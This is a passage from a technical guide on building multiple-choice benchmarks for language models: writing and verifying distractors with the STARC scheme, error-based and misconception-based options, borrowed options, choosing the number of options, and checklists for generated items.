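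Miller recommends publishing the number of parent questions beside the number of items. To estimate uncertainty by simulation, a builder should randomly draw whole families of siblings rather than single items. The software library *evalci* (2026) can do this. Small tests need more care, because in simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that accounted for the families gave intervals that contained the true score as often as they should at every sample size. If part of the test is to stay secret, each family should be either all public or all secret, because public items may reveal the context of their hidden siblings.

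### When to leave a question whole

More than half of the roughly 800 problems in *ATLAS* have several parts. *ATLAS* leaves these problems whole to test whether models can follow complex instructions and keep track of a long context. A model returns its answers as a list, and a grading model labels each one. The grading instructions require all parts to match and allow no partial credit.

All-or-nothing marking suits questions whose answers are useful only if every part is correct. A prescription needs both the right drug and the right dose, and a pair of values solves two equations only if both values are correct. The rule suits the MAVS problem less well, since a model could know which region of the protein binds RNA without knowing what it binds to. Because the grader already labels every part, a builder can publish the average over parts beside the all-or-nothing score. That average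 shows where the model fails, much as splitting would, but the model still has to handle all the parts at once.

A select-all-that-apply question has one stem and several correct options. One about the water plant might ask which events happened after 2010. The cut in output and the pump repairs would be correct options, and the plant's opening would be a wrong one. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 questions of this type, assembled from existing datasets. Its strictest score, exact match, requires every correct option and no wrong ones. The best model, o3, met this standard on only 41.8% of questions, although its average precision, the share of chosen options that were correct, was 87.5%. Most models chose too few options, and every model chose the right number less than half the time.

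To find out what made questions with several correct options difficult, Xu and colleagues split them. A question with three correct options and six wrong ones became three questions, each with one correct option and all six wrong ones. They counted the original as solved only if the model answered all three correctly. The average score of three models rose from 33.0% to 45.5%. Telling the models how many options to choose, without splitting the questions, raised it to 54.0%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in deciding how many options to pick rather than in recognising the correct ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

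Select-all questions work well when the task requires completeness, such as a moderator tagging every kind of abuse in a post. Single-answer items are better for finding out which facts a model knows. A builder who wants to keep the select-all format can give partial credit with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of options that are both chosen and correct by the number that are chosen, correct or both. o3 scored 73.9% on that measure.

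An ordinary multiple-choice question can also have a two-part answer if each option is a pair, like the pairs of percentages in Islam and colleagues' convertible-bond item. However, a solver that works out only one percentage can rule out every pair in which that percentage is wrong, so the item tests both calculations only if some wrong pairs contain one correct figure.

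## Wrong answers tied to a passage: the STARC scheme

Poorly chosen wrong options can let a solver skip part of the work, as they could in the convertible-bond item. They can also spoil a simple question such as "Why did the council cut the water plant's output by a third?" If the wrong options were a football match, a new school and a royal visit, a solver could pick the correct answer, falling groundwater, without reading the passage.

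Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, proposed a scheme that gives each option a fixed relation to the passage. (The name stands for Structured Annotations for Reading Comprehension.) The writer marks two stretches of text. The critical span holds the information that answers the question, and the distractor span is another stretch, from which the writer builds a wrong option. Either one can cross sentence boundaries or consist of separate pieces. There are four options:

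- A is the correct answer. It relies on the critical span but normally avoids its exact words.
- B is a plausible misunderstanding of the critical span.
- C is a wrong answer that draws on the distractor span. It may borrow key words from there, or state a fact that is true according to the passage but doesn't answer the question.
- D sounds plausible but has no support anywhere in the passage. It often appeals to general knowledge.

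The answers are ordered from full comprehension to none. Someone who picks B has found the right part of the passage but misunderstood it. Someone who picks C has taken in something from the wrong part. Someone who picks D shows no sign of having read the passage. A builder can therefore learn from the wrong answers as well as from the score. Two models that both score 80% have different weaknesses if one's errors are mostly B and the other's are mostly D.

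Berzak and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a news article about Bolivia, which had won an exemption from a 1961 drugs convention so that its indigenous people could chew coca leaves. Bolivia had argued that the convention conflicted with its new constitution. The article mentions in passing that the convention is the framework for international drugs policy. The question is "What was the purpose of the 1961 Convention on Drugs?"

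| Type | Option | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Regulating international policy on drugs | Rewords the description of the convention |
| B | Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves | Mistakes the exemption for the purpose of the whole convention |
| C | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution | Borrows the constitution from a later sentence |
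| D | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers | Fits common ideas about drug treaties, but the passage never mentions extradition |

The wrong options illustrate their types well, but the item isn't perfect. B has 13 words and A has five, and someone who knows roughly what an international convention does could guess A without the passage.

### Making the options look alike

Test-takers can often eliminate options by comparing them, so Berzak and colleagues also give rules for the whole set. The options should have similar lengths across the test, and within each question where possible. All four should be worded similarly, or all four differently. If three options look alike and one stands out, each of the four types should be the odd one out equally often. Otherwise a test-taker could learn that the unusual option is usually right, or usually wrong.

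They also advise against making B the opposite of A, because a pair of opposites suggests that one of the two is correct. A solver who ignores the other options then has a one-in-two chance of guessing right instead of one in four. Questions should not require arithmetic, much outside knowledge or speculation, such as guessing a person's opinion on an issue that the passage doesn't connect with them.

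*LvBench* (2023), a test of how well models understand long videos, shows why these rules matter. It first used ChatGPT to write distractors, but they tended to be longer than the correct answer and to resemble one another in sentence structure. Models could use these differences to find the correct answer, so *LvBench* switched to human writers. Newer models may follow instructions about length and wording more reliably, and a program can easily check the length.

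### Four options for the water plant

In the water-plant passage, the critical span is the second sentence, which describes the cut in output and the survey. The third sentence, about the pump repairs in 2014, can serve as the distractor span. The item could then read:

> Why did the council cut the water plant's output by a third?
>
> A. The underground water level was dropping.
>
> B. The town's water use was falling.
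>
> C. The plant's pumps were undergoing repairs.
>
> D. The plant's energy costs were rising.

Option A rewords the survey's finding. Option B keeps the word "falling" from the passage but attaches it to water use, so a solver that matches words without understanding the sentence may prefer it to the correct answer. Option C describes repairs that did happen, but three years after the cut. Option D is an ordinary reason to reduce production, but the passage contains nothing about energy. All four options have six words and the same grammatical form.

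Small changes could spoil the item. If C were "The plant's pumps were failing", a solver could argue that pumps in need of repair in 2014 might already have been failing in 2011. "The underground water level was rising" would make a poor B because it is the opposite of A.

### OneStopQA and its comparison with RACE

Berzak and colleagues used the scheme to write *OneStopQA*, which contains 486 questions on 162 paragraphs from 30 Guardian articles. Each paragraph has advanced, intermediate and elementary versions, and every question works with all three, giving 1,458 question-paragraph pairs. People wrote all the questions and options and marked the spans.

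The STARC paper compared its own test with RACE, a reading benchmark built from English exams for Chinese school pupils. Most of the experiments used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers had to train for each task, so its scores are now of historical interest. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Measure | OneStopQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's accuracy with the passage | 86.0% | 82.9% |
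| RoBERTa's accuracy with the passage hidden | 37.2% | 47.1% |
| Online participants' accuracy with the passage hidden | 32% | 39% |
| Questions that all three judges said had no single right answer | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Estimated ceiling for a perfect reader | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| Students' accuracy in a laboratory | 95.3% | 84.7% |

A score with the passage hidden is more informative when compared with the score with the passage shown. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) uses both conditions to judge items written by language models. In the 2020 data, showing the passage raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 48.8 percentage points on OneStopQA and 35.8 on RACE. The gains for online participants were almost identical, at about 49 and 36 points. By this measure, OneStopQA depended more on reading the passage than RACE did, for both people and the model.

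To estimate the ceiling, Berzak and colleagues gave each valid question one point. A question without exactly one right answer earned one point divided by the average number of answers the judges accepted. For instance, if the judges accepted two answers on average, a perfect reader would pick the recorded answer half the time. They treated a question with no correct answer as if all four were correct, which gave it a quarter of a point. RoBERTa was within six points of the ceiling on RACE, so much of the apparent room for improvement came from faulty questions.

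Matching words also worked poorly on OneStopQA. A simple program that picks the option whose words best match a stretch of the passage scored 28.2%, barely above chance, compared with 33.9% on RACE. The wording of a OneStopQA question also gives little indication of where the answer is. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) measured a single-word overlap of 33% between the questions and their critical spans, and 28% between the questions and the rest of the passage.

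These results favour OneStopQA, but they don't isolate the effect of the scheme. A second person reviewed every draft question in OneStopQA, and then 32 online participants tried each question before and after reading the paragraph. Questions that more than 60% answered correctly before reading were marked for possible revision, as were distractors that more than 30% chose after reading. RACE collected existing exam questions from websites and had no such pilot, so the pilot probably explains some of the difference in guessing.

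RoBERTa also had more opportunity to learn the habits of RACE's question writers than those of OneStopQA's. Berzak and colleagues hid the passages during both training and testing, and they had nearly 88,000 training questions from RACE but only about 900 from OneStopQA. However, people without this training also guessed RACE's answers more easily, so training can't explain the whole gap.

RACE also sets a low standard. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023), in *EMBRACE*, checked 3,424 questions from its high-school test by hand and found only 200 with no problem in the text, question or options. Many of the faults were as small as a missing space, but 283 questions had overlapping options, which can leave more than one defensible answer. A test could be better than RACE and still be mediocre, though OneStopQA's rate of invalid questions, 3.4%, is low in itself. That figure counts only questions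 that all three judges rejected.

### Removing the marked spans

The span markings allow a more precise test than hiding the whole passage. If a writer has marked the critical span correctly, removing it should make the question unanswerable, while removing the rest of the passage should have little effect. Berzak and colleagues retrained and tested RoBERTa under each condition and recorded how often it chose each type of option.

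| What RoBERTa saw, besides the options | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and whole passage | 86.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Question and critical span only | 87.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Question and passage without the distractor span | 87.2% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Question and passage without the critical span | 41.1% | 20.6% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Question only | 37.2% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 23.9% |
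| Passage only | 68.8% | 15.5% | 13.3% | 2.4% |

Most of the results fit the scheme. Without the critical span, accuracy fell to within four points of the score with no passage, so the spans contained nearly all the useful information. When RoBERTa was given only the critical span, it almost never chose C, which draws on another part of the text, but it still chose B about a tenth of the time.

With the critical span removed, RoBERTa chose C less often than it did with no passage at all. This is surprising because C is then usually the only option with any support left in the passage. Berzak and colleagues left the explanation for future work. RoBERTa was also trained on passages without their critical spans, where the option that echoed the remaining text was regularly wrong, so it may have learned to avoid that option. A current model that answers without such training might behave differently.

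The last row shows a weakness. With the question hidden, RoBERTa still scored 68.8% on OneStopQA, compared with 60.8% on RACE. OneStopQA's correct answers always follow from the passage, so a solver can do well by choosing whichever option is true according to the text. The best protection is a C option that is also true but answers a different question. In the water-plant item, for example, C describes repairs that did happen, so a solver needs the question to rule it out.

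With the whole passage, RoBERTa also chose the wrong answers in the expected order, B most often, then C, then D. Online participants did the same (10.3%, 6.8% and 2.2%). The laboratory results followed the same order but add little evidence because twelve students gave only 216 answers to OneStopQA questions. The reported rates amount to about five choices of B, four of C and one of D.

### Having a language model write the options

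All of this evidence concerns options that people wrote and revised. Few benchmark builders have reported giving a language model a scheme like STARC. The closest example may be *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 8,036 questions about hospital discharge summaries, each with one correct and four wrong answers. It also pairs each question with a companion question that asks where in the notes the evidence is.

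Gemini first wrote the questions and returned the supporting facts for each, with their location and exact text. In a separate step, it proposed six kinds of wrong answer. Some resemble C, such as a diagnosis taken from elsewhere in the notes. An answer that reverses cause and effect resembles B, and a plausible treatment that the notes never mention resembles D. Gemini then wrote the options and explained why each incorrect one was wrong.

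The questions form a series about one patient, so a wrong option can also build on an earlier mistake. In one published draft, a wrong answer to the first question is that the patient developed a urinary infection. A suggested wrong answer to the next is that a repeat test showed the infection had cleared. A model that made the first mistake could easily choose the second option.

Twelve medical experts reviewed the results, with one expert per patient. They removed 33 of the 1,000 sets of questions and revised 156 (0.5%) of the 32,144 wrong answers in the rest. Even if every revised option belonged to a different question, fewer than 2% of the questions would have been affected. The low revision rate is encouraging, but reviewers were told to revise an option marked wrong only if it was actually correct, so the rate doesn't show how many of the other options were attractive or matched their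 intended type.

Reviewers revised wrong options about ten times as often (5.2%) in the questions about evidence, where each option lists sections of the notes. Hospital notes often repeat the same fact, so a section chosen as a wrong answer may well have supported the correct answer. A distractor span in any long document could do the same, so a verifier should search the whole document for a second passage that supports the correct answer.

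The strongest models answer most of these questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on the medical questions, but 88.4% on the questions about evidence. Options of this kind may now be more useful for showing how leading models fail than for ranking them.

### Instructions and checks for a generator

A builder who adapts STARC should ask the generator to return the question, the four options, both spans copied word for word, and a sentence that explains the misunderstanding behind B. For the water-plant item, the sentence might be "The reader thinks that water use, rather than groundwater, was falling." A verifier can then check each part separately.

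| Part | Check | Water-plant draft that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both spans | A program finds each one in the passage and confirms that they don't overlap | A critical span that the generator has reworded |
| A | A solver can choose it from the critical span alone, and a program finds no long phrase copied from the span | "A survey found that groundwater was falling" |
| B | A verifier confirms that it contradicts the critical span | "The survey had found a water problem" |
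| C | A verifier confirms that it draws on the distractor span and doesn't answer the question | "The plant's pumps were failing" |
| D | A verifier searches the whole passage and finds no support for it | "The council wanted to protect the groundwater" |
| The whole set | A program compares lengths, and a verifier looks for opposites and an odd one out | "The underground water level was rising" as B |

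The check on B works only if the verifier reads the option together with the question. By itself, "The town's water use was falling" doesn't contradict the passage, because water use and groundwater could both have been falling. As an answer to the question, it means the cut was made because water use was falling, but the critical span gives a different reason.

The STARC rule is looser, since B only has to be a plausible misunderstanding. For example, a *OneStopQA* question asks what a report predicts will happen if the world adopts western diets. The correct answer is a shortage of water for growing food, and B is a shortage of drinking water. The report's statement about crops doesn't rule out a shortage of drinking water, so a strict verifier might reject B even though it is a natural misreading. If drafts are easy to produce, losing a few good options is probably worth it to have fewer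 questions with a second right answer.

Once an item passes, a solver can try it with the critical span removed. If the solver still picks A, the item may be guessable, or another part of the passage may support the answer. A solver guessing at random would pick A one time in four, so a builder should use several solvers or repeat the trial with the options in different orders. Berzak and colleagues suggested using span removal to find individual faulty items, but in their experiments they measured only averages over the whole dataset.

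The options also need random shuffling before release, because the generator always writes A first and because the order of the options can otherwise follow the order of the passage. In RACE's high-school test, Zyrianova and colleagues found that the text behind the first option tended to come near the beginning of the passage, and the text behind the last option near the end.

### Why type D needs the passage

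A type D answer is wrong only because the passage doesn't support it. That is enough when the solver has the passage and the question asks what the passage contains. Without the passage, the solver has to answer from knowledge of the world, and the type D answer may be true.

In the question about western diets, for example, option D is "Obesity rates around the world will rise", a reasonable prediction that isn't in the article. The question begins by naming the report, so a reader with the article can reject D. If a builder removed the article and asked only what would happen if the whole world adopted western diets, D would be at least as defensible as the recorded answer. Likewise, if the water plant were real, its energy costs might have been rising in 2011, and the council might have given that as a second reason for the cut.

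Hiding the passage also makes D more tempting. In the guessing experiment by Berzak and colleagues, people chose D 27.5% of the time, compared with 21.1% for B and 19.5% for C. Unlike B and C, which reflect details of a particular text, D appeals to what people already believe.

Even D's lack of support can be hard to judge. In a draft by Kim and colleagues, the notes record that a patient received preventive antibiotics around an operation but don't name the drug. Gemini suggested a single dose of cefazolin as a wrong answer. According to Gemini's own explanation, cefazolin is a standard choice for this operation, so the "wrong" answer could easily be true. The published material doesn't show whether the final test used this idea.

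Type D options are common even when question writers follow no formal scheme. Of the 1,181 RACE questions that Zyrianova and colleagues analysed for difficulty, 518 had at least one distractor based on information from outside the text. Anyone reusing such questions without their passages should replace those distractors, because an option can be missing from the passage and still be true. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept a wrong option for stand-alone questions only if evidence in the source contradicted it.

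## Wrong answers for questions without a passage

A stand-alone question about chemistry or finance needs distractors that are factually wrong, so STARC's type D, which only has to lack support in the passage, doesn't work. If a builder asks a generator only for three plausible wrong answers, the output includes no reason why each one is wrong, and a verifier has little to check. Many builders therefore start from a specific error and have the generator work out the answer that error would produce.

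### Named errors of reasoning

In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated a test covering 16 subjects from textbook material. A model first extracts a chain of reasoning from the text, about nine steps long on average, and lists the conditions under which it holds. The generator then writes a question about the chain, along with three wrong answers based on logical errors it chooses from a list of five.

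One of the published chains explains electrolysis, in which an electric current splits a compound. A question about it might ask how electrolysis separates molten salt into sodium and chlorine. The key could be "The voltage drives the salt's ions to the electrodes, where they gain or lose electrons." Each of the five errors then suggests a distractor:

| Error | Possible distractor |
|---|---|
| Reversed cause | The ions drift to the electrodes, and their movement creates the voltage. |
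| Missing precondition | The voltage drives the ions to the electrodes whether or not the salt has melted. |
| Wrong order of steps | The ions gain or lose electrons, and the voltage then drives them to the electrodes. |
| Overgeneralisation | The voltage drives ions to the electrodes, as it would in any liquid. |
| Wrong mechanism | The current heats the salt until it breaks apart into its elements. |

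The instructions also require all options to have the same grammatical form and similar lengths, usually 20 to 60 words. Options that long have room for a subtle error, but they also contain more claims for a verifier to check.

An option made with an error from the list always differs from the source, but it may still be true. The electrolysis chain requires a liquid electrolyte (the substance that carries the ions). Dropping that condition could produce the option "Electrolysis can also work with a solid electrolyte", which is true, since some devices that make hydrogen from steam use a solid ceramic one. Reversing cause and effect can also produce a true option when each influences the other, as poverty and poor health do. Pan and colleagues also make distractors by cutting a chain short, which may leave a statement that is incomplete but true.

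Such options work best when the source clearly shows that they are wrong. One of their questions concerns a World Trade Organization ruling on Japan's rules for testing plant varieties. A model they had trained chose an alternative that the United States had proposed but the panel had not adopted. The option is tempting because it comes from the same dispute, but the ruling shows that it is wrong.

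### Misconceptions

Teachers often base distractors on mistakes they have seen. The correct answer to ⅓ ÷ ½ is ⅔, but a pupil who forgets to turn the second fraction upside down before multiplying will get ⅙. Anyone who picks ⅙ has probably made that mistake. The option −⅔ would also be wrong, but picking it wouldn't reveal much about the pupil's thinking.

In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) studied how language models invent student mistakes without any data from real pupils. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 a set of 429 school mathematics questions, each of which already had three expert-written distractors, then labelled the steps in 240 samples of the models' written reasoning. In more than 90% of the samples, the model worked through a full solution before proposing any wrong answers. In roughly three-quarters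 of those, it then introduced an error at a particular step of that solution. Superficial changes, such as a different sign, appeared in only about 3%.

Reasoning in writing first greatly improved DeepSeek's distractors. They included 52% of the expert-written ones, compared with 34% when it had to give them immediately. More importantly for a benchmark builder, the number of distractors that were actually correct answers fell from 0.39 per question to 0.02. With three distractors per question, that is a drop from about one in eight to fewer than one in a hundred.

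Zengaffinen and colleagues then examined where the process fails. DeepSeek imitated specified mistakes well, giving an answer consistent with the mistake 92% of the time, but it had more trouble finding the right solution and choosing among its own candidates. In 30 questions with poor results, it had discarded about one usable distractor per question on average. Including the correct answer in the prompt raised the match with the expert-written distractors from 52% to 56%. A prompt that spelled out every stage of the process reached 55%, but that gain was not statistically significant. The improvement from supplying the answer is small, but it takes almost no extra work for a builder who already has a verified answer key.

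A low match with the experts doesn't necessarily mean the distractors are bad, because one misconception can lead to several wrong answers. A misconception can also lead to the right answer. A pupil who thinks 3² means 3 × 2 will get 6, which is wrong, but will correctly answer 4 for 2². A program should therefore compare every distractor with the key.

A builder with records of students' answers can learn which wrong answers people tend to choose. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, used data from a South Korean learning platform, where hundreds of students had answered each question on programming, databases or machine learning. They trained a small model to predict which of two wrong answers more students would choose. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4o with three worked examples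 and 50% for chance. They then used its predictions to train a generator of wrong answers. Language models may not share students' misconceptions, so someone building a test for models could instead ask several models the question without options and collect their wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues also describe a problem with questions such as "Which of these statements is incorrect?" The correct answer is a false statement, so the distractors must be true. Their generator still tended strongly to write false distractors, each of which would be another correct answer. They solved this by having the generator determine whether the distractors should be true or false before writing them.

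### Errors in a calculation

For numerical questions, a program can make the mistakes. Suppose the stem asks what a payment of 1,000 due in two years is worth today, at 5% interest compounded yearly. The key is

$$\frac{1000}{1.05^2} = 907.03,$$

and three simple slips give the distractors:

| Distractor | Calculation | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| 909.09 | 1,000 ÷ 1.10 | Uses simple interest |
| 952.38 | 1,000 ÷ 1.05 | Discounts for only one year |
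| 1,102.50 | 1,000 × 1.05² | Adds interest instead of removing it |

Each option comes with the calculation that produced it, so a verifier can confirm both the number and why it is wrong. The same method works on longer problems. In the convertible-bond question from Islam and colleagues, where liabilities are 40% of assets, a solver who forgets that the converted bonds are now equity would count them as liabilities and get 60%.

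The weakest option in the table is 909.09, because it is only 0.23% above the key. If a builder also uses the question without options and accepts any answer within 1%, a model that used simple interest will get full marks. A verifier that recalculates the answer with the same tolerance would find two correct options. Changing the term to ten years solves the problem, because the correct value is then 613.91 and the simple-interest slip gives 666.67, which is 8.6% higher.

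The stem also needs the words "compounded yearly", because without them a solver could defend 909.09 as the right answer. The option 1,102.50 is certainly wrong but fairly weak, since anyone who knows that a future payment is worth less today can reject it without calculating. Two different mistakes can also produce the same number, so the program should compare the distractors with one another as well as with the key.

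### Borrowed options and mixed generators

Some wrong answers can be recognized by their style. In *SUREON*, Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026) built a test of questions about videos of surgery. GPT-5 wrote the first version from the narration in surgeons' teaching videos. The correct answers came from the surgeons' explanations, while the wrong answers came from GPT-5's general knowledge. The wrong answers were shorter and vaguer, and they had the model's typical vocabulary and sentence structure.

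To measure the problem, the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the questions and options without the videos. It chose the correct answer 57.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. To fix this, they used a search program to find, for each question, up to 100 correct answers to other questions of the same type, favouring similar operations. Three models used these answers as examples of style and wrote six distractors each. A program then drew the final set at random from the 18, ensuring that it came from more than one model.

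The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the questions and options, still without the videos, to see whether it could learn to recognise the correct answers. The results with three distractors were:

| Source of the distractors | Accuracy without the video | Accuracy without the video, after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's original options | 57.7% | 81.8% |
| Correct answers to other questions | 55.6% | 69.9% |
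| Qwen3.5 | 44.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5 with style examples | 41.5% | 78.3% |
| Three models with style examples | 40.1% | 78.9% |

The full remedy lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 17.6 points, but mixing generators contributed little. Style examples reduced accuracy by 3 to 11 points, depending on the generator, and the mixture was less than one point better than the best single model with examples. One possible reason is that the three generators wrote similar distractors. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different models resembled one another but generally not the ones people had written.

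After training, the model still chose the correct answer 78.9% of the time with three distractors and 72.5% with six, where chance would be 14.3%. Some of that success may reflect real knowledge of surgery, since certain steps usually follow others, but the options clearly still contained patterns that a model could learn. The trained model did worst when the distractors were correct answers to other questions. All the options then had a similar origin, so their style revealed less about which one was correct.

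Borrowing options has a serious drawback, because an answer that was wrong for one question can be right for another. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) added five borrowed options to each of 12,000 Turkish exam questions that already had five. A search program found candidates from the same subject, and a language model had to pick five of them, even when all the candidates were poor.

GPT-6 Astra answered 981 of the questions in both forms, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It got 115 questions right only with five options, and on 102 of these it chose a borrowed option when given ten. Accuracy fell 24.4 points on questions with negative wording and 5.9 points on the rest. The larger fall makes sense because a borrowed option can be another correct answer to a negative question, as "salmon" would be for "Which of these is not a mammal?"

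Reviewers also checked 200 of the ten-option questions. One set of records lists 47 as having more than one right answer, and the other lists 31, though 25 of those judgments remained unresolved. Bayram warns that the records are not independent and that the reviewers' methods are poorly documented, so the error rate is uncertain. Even so, a lower score on the longer version is not evidence that it is a better test.

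### Requiring evidence against every option

Wilcox and colleagues use a stricter rule in their Arctic-science benchmark, which tests whether models decline to answer when none of the options is right. Each question comes in two forms, one with the correct answer and one with a fourth distractor in its place, and both include the option to abstain. If a distractor happened to be true, a model that chose it in the second form would lose credit for a correct answer.

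One model writes four to six candidate wrong answers by changing a number, a category, the direction of a change, or the scope or subject of a claim. A separate verification step checks each candidate against the research paper behind the question. A candidate passes only if specific evidence in the paper contradicts it under the question's stated conditions, including place and time. It fails if a reasonable reading of the paper could support it. Four candidates that pass go into the benchmark.

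Suppose a study of one Greenland valley found that willows grew fastest after warm summers, and the question asks what kind of summer preceded the fastest growth there. "Cold summers" is a wrong answer because the finding directly contradicts it. "Wet summers" could also be correct, because the warm summers may have been wet. That option should be kept only if the researchers measured rainfall and found that the fastest growth did not follow wet summers. The question also has to name the valley, since willows elsewhere might respond differently.

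The writer does not approve its own options, and experiments by Lu and colleagues support this precaution. A person can also audit each decision by reading the evidence against the option.

The rule is sensible, but nobody has measured how well it works. No Arctic specialist reviewed the 194 questions, and Wilcox and colleagues label them as accepted by a machine and unverified. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained, and the published figures imply that it chose the recorded answer about 58% of the time when that answer was available. The questions may be hard, but without expert review nobody can tell how many of the apparent mistakes come from faulty keys or distractors.

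### Plausible or certainly false

The most tempting distractors are often close to the truth, which makes it harder to verify that they are wrong. Making options harder can increase the risk that a distractor is also correct. After writing the *SUREON* distractors, Perez, Rau and colleagues searched for combinations that a model could not solve without the video. This kind of search can favour faulty items, because a second correct option would also make a model choose the "wrong" answer. Surgeons later rejected 262 of the 602 questions they reviewed. They gave reasons for 178 of the rejections, and about 40 of those were for ambiguity or more than one correct answer.

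Some benchmark builders ask another model to rate how plausible the wrong answers are. In *SciCustom* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answers in 500 science questions an average rating of 7.9 out of 10. When it answered simplified versions of the questions without the supporting context, its accuracy was 22%, close to chance, so the options apparently revealed little about which answer was correct. But a high rating from a model doesn't show that anyone would choose a wrong answer by mistake.

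A better sign of a distractor's quality is which solvers choose it. According to the educational research that Zengaffinen and colleagues review, a good distractor attracts weaker students more than stronger ones. If 30% of weak solvers and 5% of strong ones choose an option, it is probably a good distractor. If the figures are reversed, the strong solvers may have noticed that the option is correct. A person should then check the item, because strong models can also make the same mistake as each other.

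Being sure that a distractor is wrong should take priority over making it plausible. If one of three distractors is obviously wrong, a guesser's chance only rises from one in four to one in three, but if one is also correct, a solver who knows the subject may lose the mark.

### How many distractors to write

More options make guessing less profitable. If a model knows a share $p$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random among $k$ options, its expected score is

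$$p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. But each additional distractor could also be a right answer. If 3% of distractors are accidentally correct, independently of one another, about 9% of questions with three distractors will have more than one right answer. With nine distractors, the share rises to about 24%.

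The usual correction for guessing can't repair this. It estimates what a model knows from its score $a$ as

$$\frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Bayram applied the formula to GPT-6 Astra's results and got estimates of 92.1% with five options and 81.2% with ten, so the gap was as large as before. The formula assumes that every error comes from a lack of knowledge, which is false if some of the borrowed options are correct.

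Evidence on the number of options is mixed. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) cites earlier work in which accuracy did not differ significantly between two, three and four options. Its own experiments compared five options with 11. GPT-4o and the Llama models showed no significant difference on arithmetic problems, but every model showed one on a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

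A builder can test the effect of distractors directly by changing them while keeping the questions the same. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) did this with 30 Korean-language items and between four and 100 options. For each item and number of options, it drew a new set of distractors 1,000 times and shuffled the position of the correct answer. This separates the effect of the number of options from the effect of one unusually good or bad distractor, but it requires a large pool of options that are certain to be wrong.

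Three distractors are a sensible default for most generated tests. The generator should write five or six, so that the verifier can reject doubtful ones and still leave three. If only two pass, using those two is better than adding a third that might be correct.

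## Verifying and repairing items

Generators can write far more questions and distractors than people can read, so builders usually run their checks in sequence, starting with those that take the least effort. A program applies format rules and removes duplicates, a model judges the remaining items against a checklist, and people read what is left. The order matters most for the human reviewers, who may need 24 minutes per item, as Islam and colleagues' experts did. They should not spend that time on items with defects a program can catch, such as a missing option.

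### Format rules and duplicates

Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2026), in *Generate-Then-Validate*, used Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, to write 8,200 multiple-choice questions for a school course in environmental science. A program then discarded duplicates and any item with one of these faults:

- a stem or explanation of fewer than 10 characters
- an option that was empty, repeated or shorter than five characters
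- "all of the above" or "none of the above" as an option
- "yes", "no", "true" or "false" as an option
- an option beginning with "both" or "neither"

This step removed 2,157 drafts, just over a quarter, at almost no cost, but the rules don't suit every test. The five-character minimum would reject the water-plant item whose options are 1998, 2011 and 2014, and the ban on "none of the above" would reject every item in Islam and colleagues' benchmark. A builder should read a sample of the items each rule removes before trusting that rule.

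A program can find identical questions by comparing their text. The usual way to find questions with the same meaning but different wording is to convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the lists are. Removing duplicates before the model check avoids verifying the same question twice. The search is worth repeating after any repairs, because a rewritten question can end up close to another one.

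### Checklists for a model

If a model checks each question against a list of separate requirements, instead of deciding only whether the question is "good", the builder can see which requirements led to each rejection.

In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) built a cybersecurity model and a test of 30,000 multiple-choice items to go with it. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, generated and verified the items. Verification had two stages. In the first, the verifier read an item with its key, explanation and source text, wrote out its reasoning on eight requirements, and passed the item only if it met all eight. In the second, it scored each remaining item from 0 to 10 for clarity, correctness and value as a test question. Suryanto and colleagues kept items that scored above 8 and sampled randomly from them to balance the topics. Scores are useful when more items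 pass than the test needs, because a pass or fail verdict can't rank them.

*ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter list of five requirements. Its items test what a model remembers about individual software tools, such as a service that supplies betting odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each item from the tool's description, then checked it against the list in a separate call and named any requirements the item failed.

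| Part of the item | RedSage's eight requirements | ToolSense's five requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | Makes sense without the source or other questions | Is specific to this tool; refers to it as "this tool" and never by name |
| Key | Is the only correct answer | Has direct, unambiguous support in the description |
| Distractors | Are realistic and closely related to the key | Are plausible for a similar tool but clearly wrong for this one |
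| Set of options | Has exactly four, labelled A to D, with the key marked | Has four clearly different options |
| Whole item | Agrees with its explanation and source; uses facts that won't change; matters to cybersecurity; follows the required layout | No further requirement |

Some of these requirements don't need a model. A program can count the options, check the layout and search the stem for the tool's name, so the model only has to check the key and the distractors.

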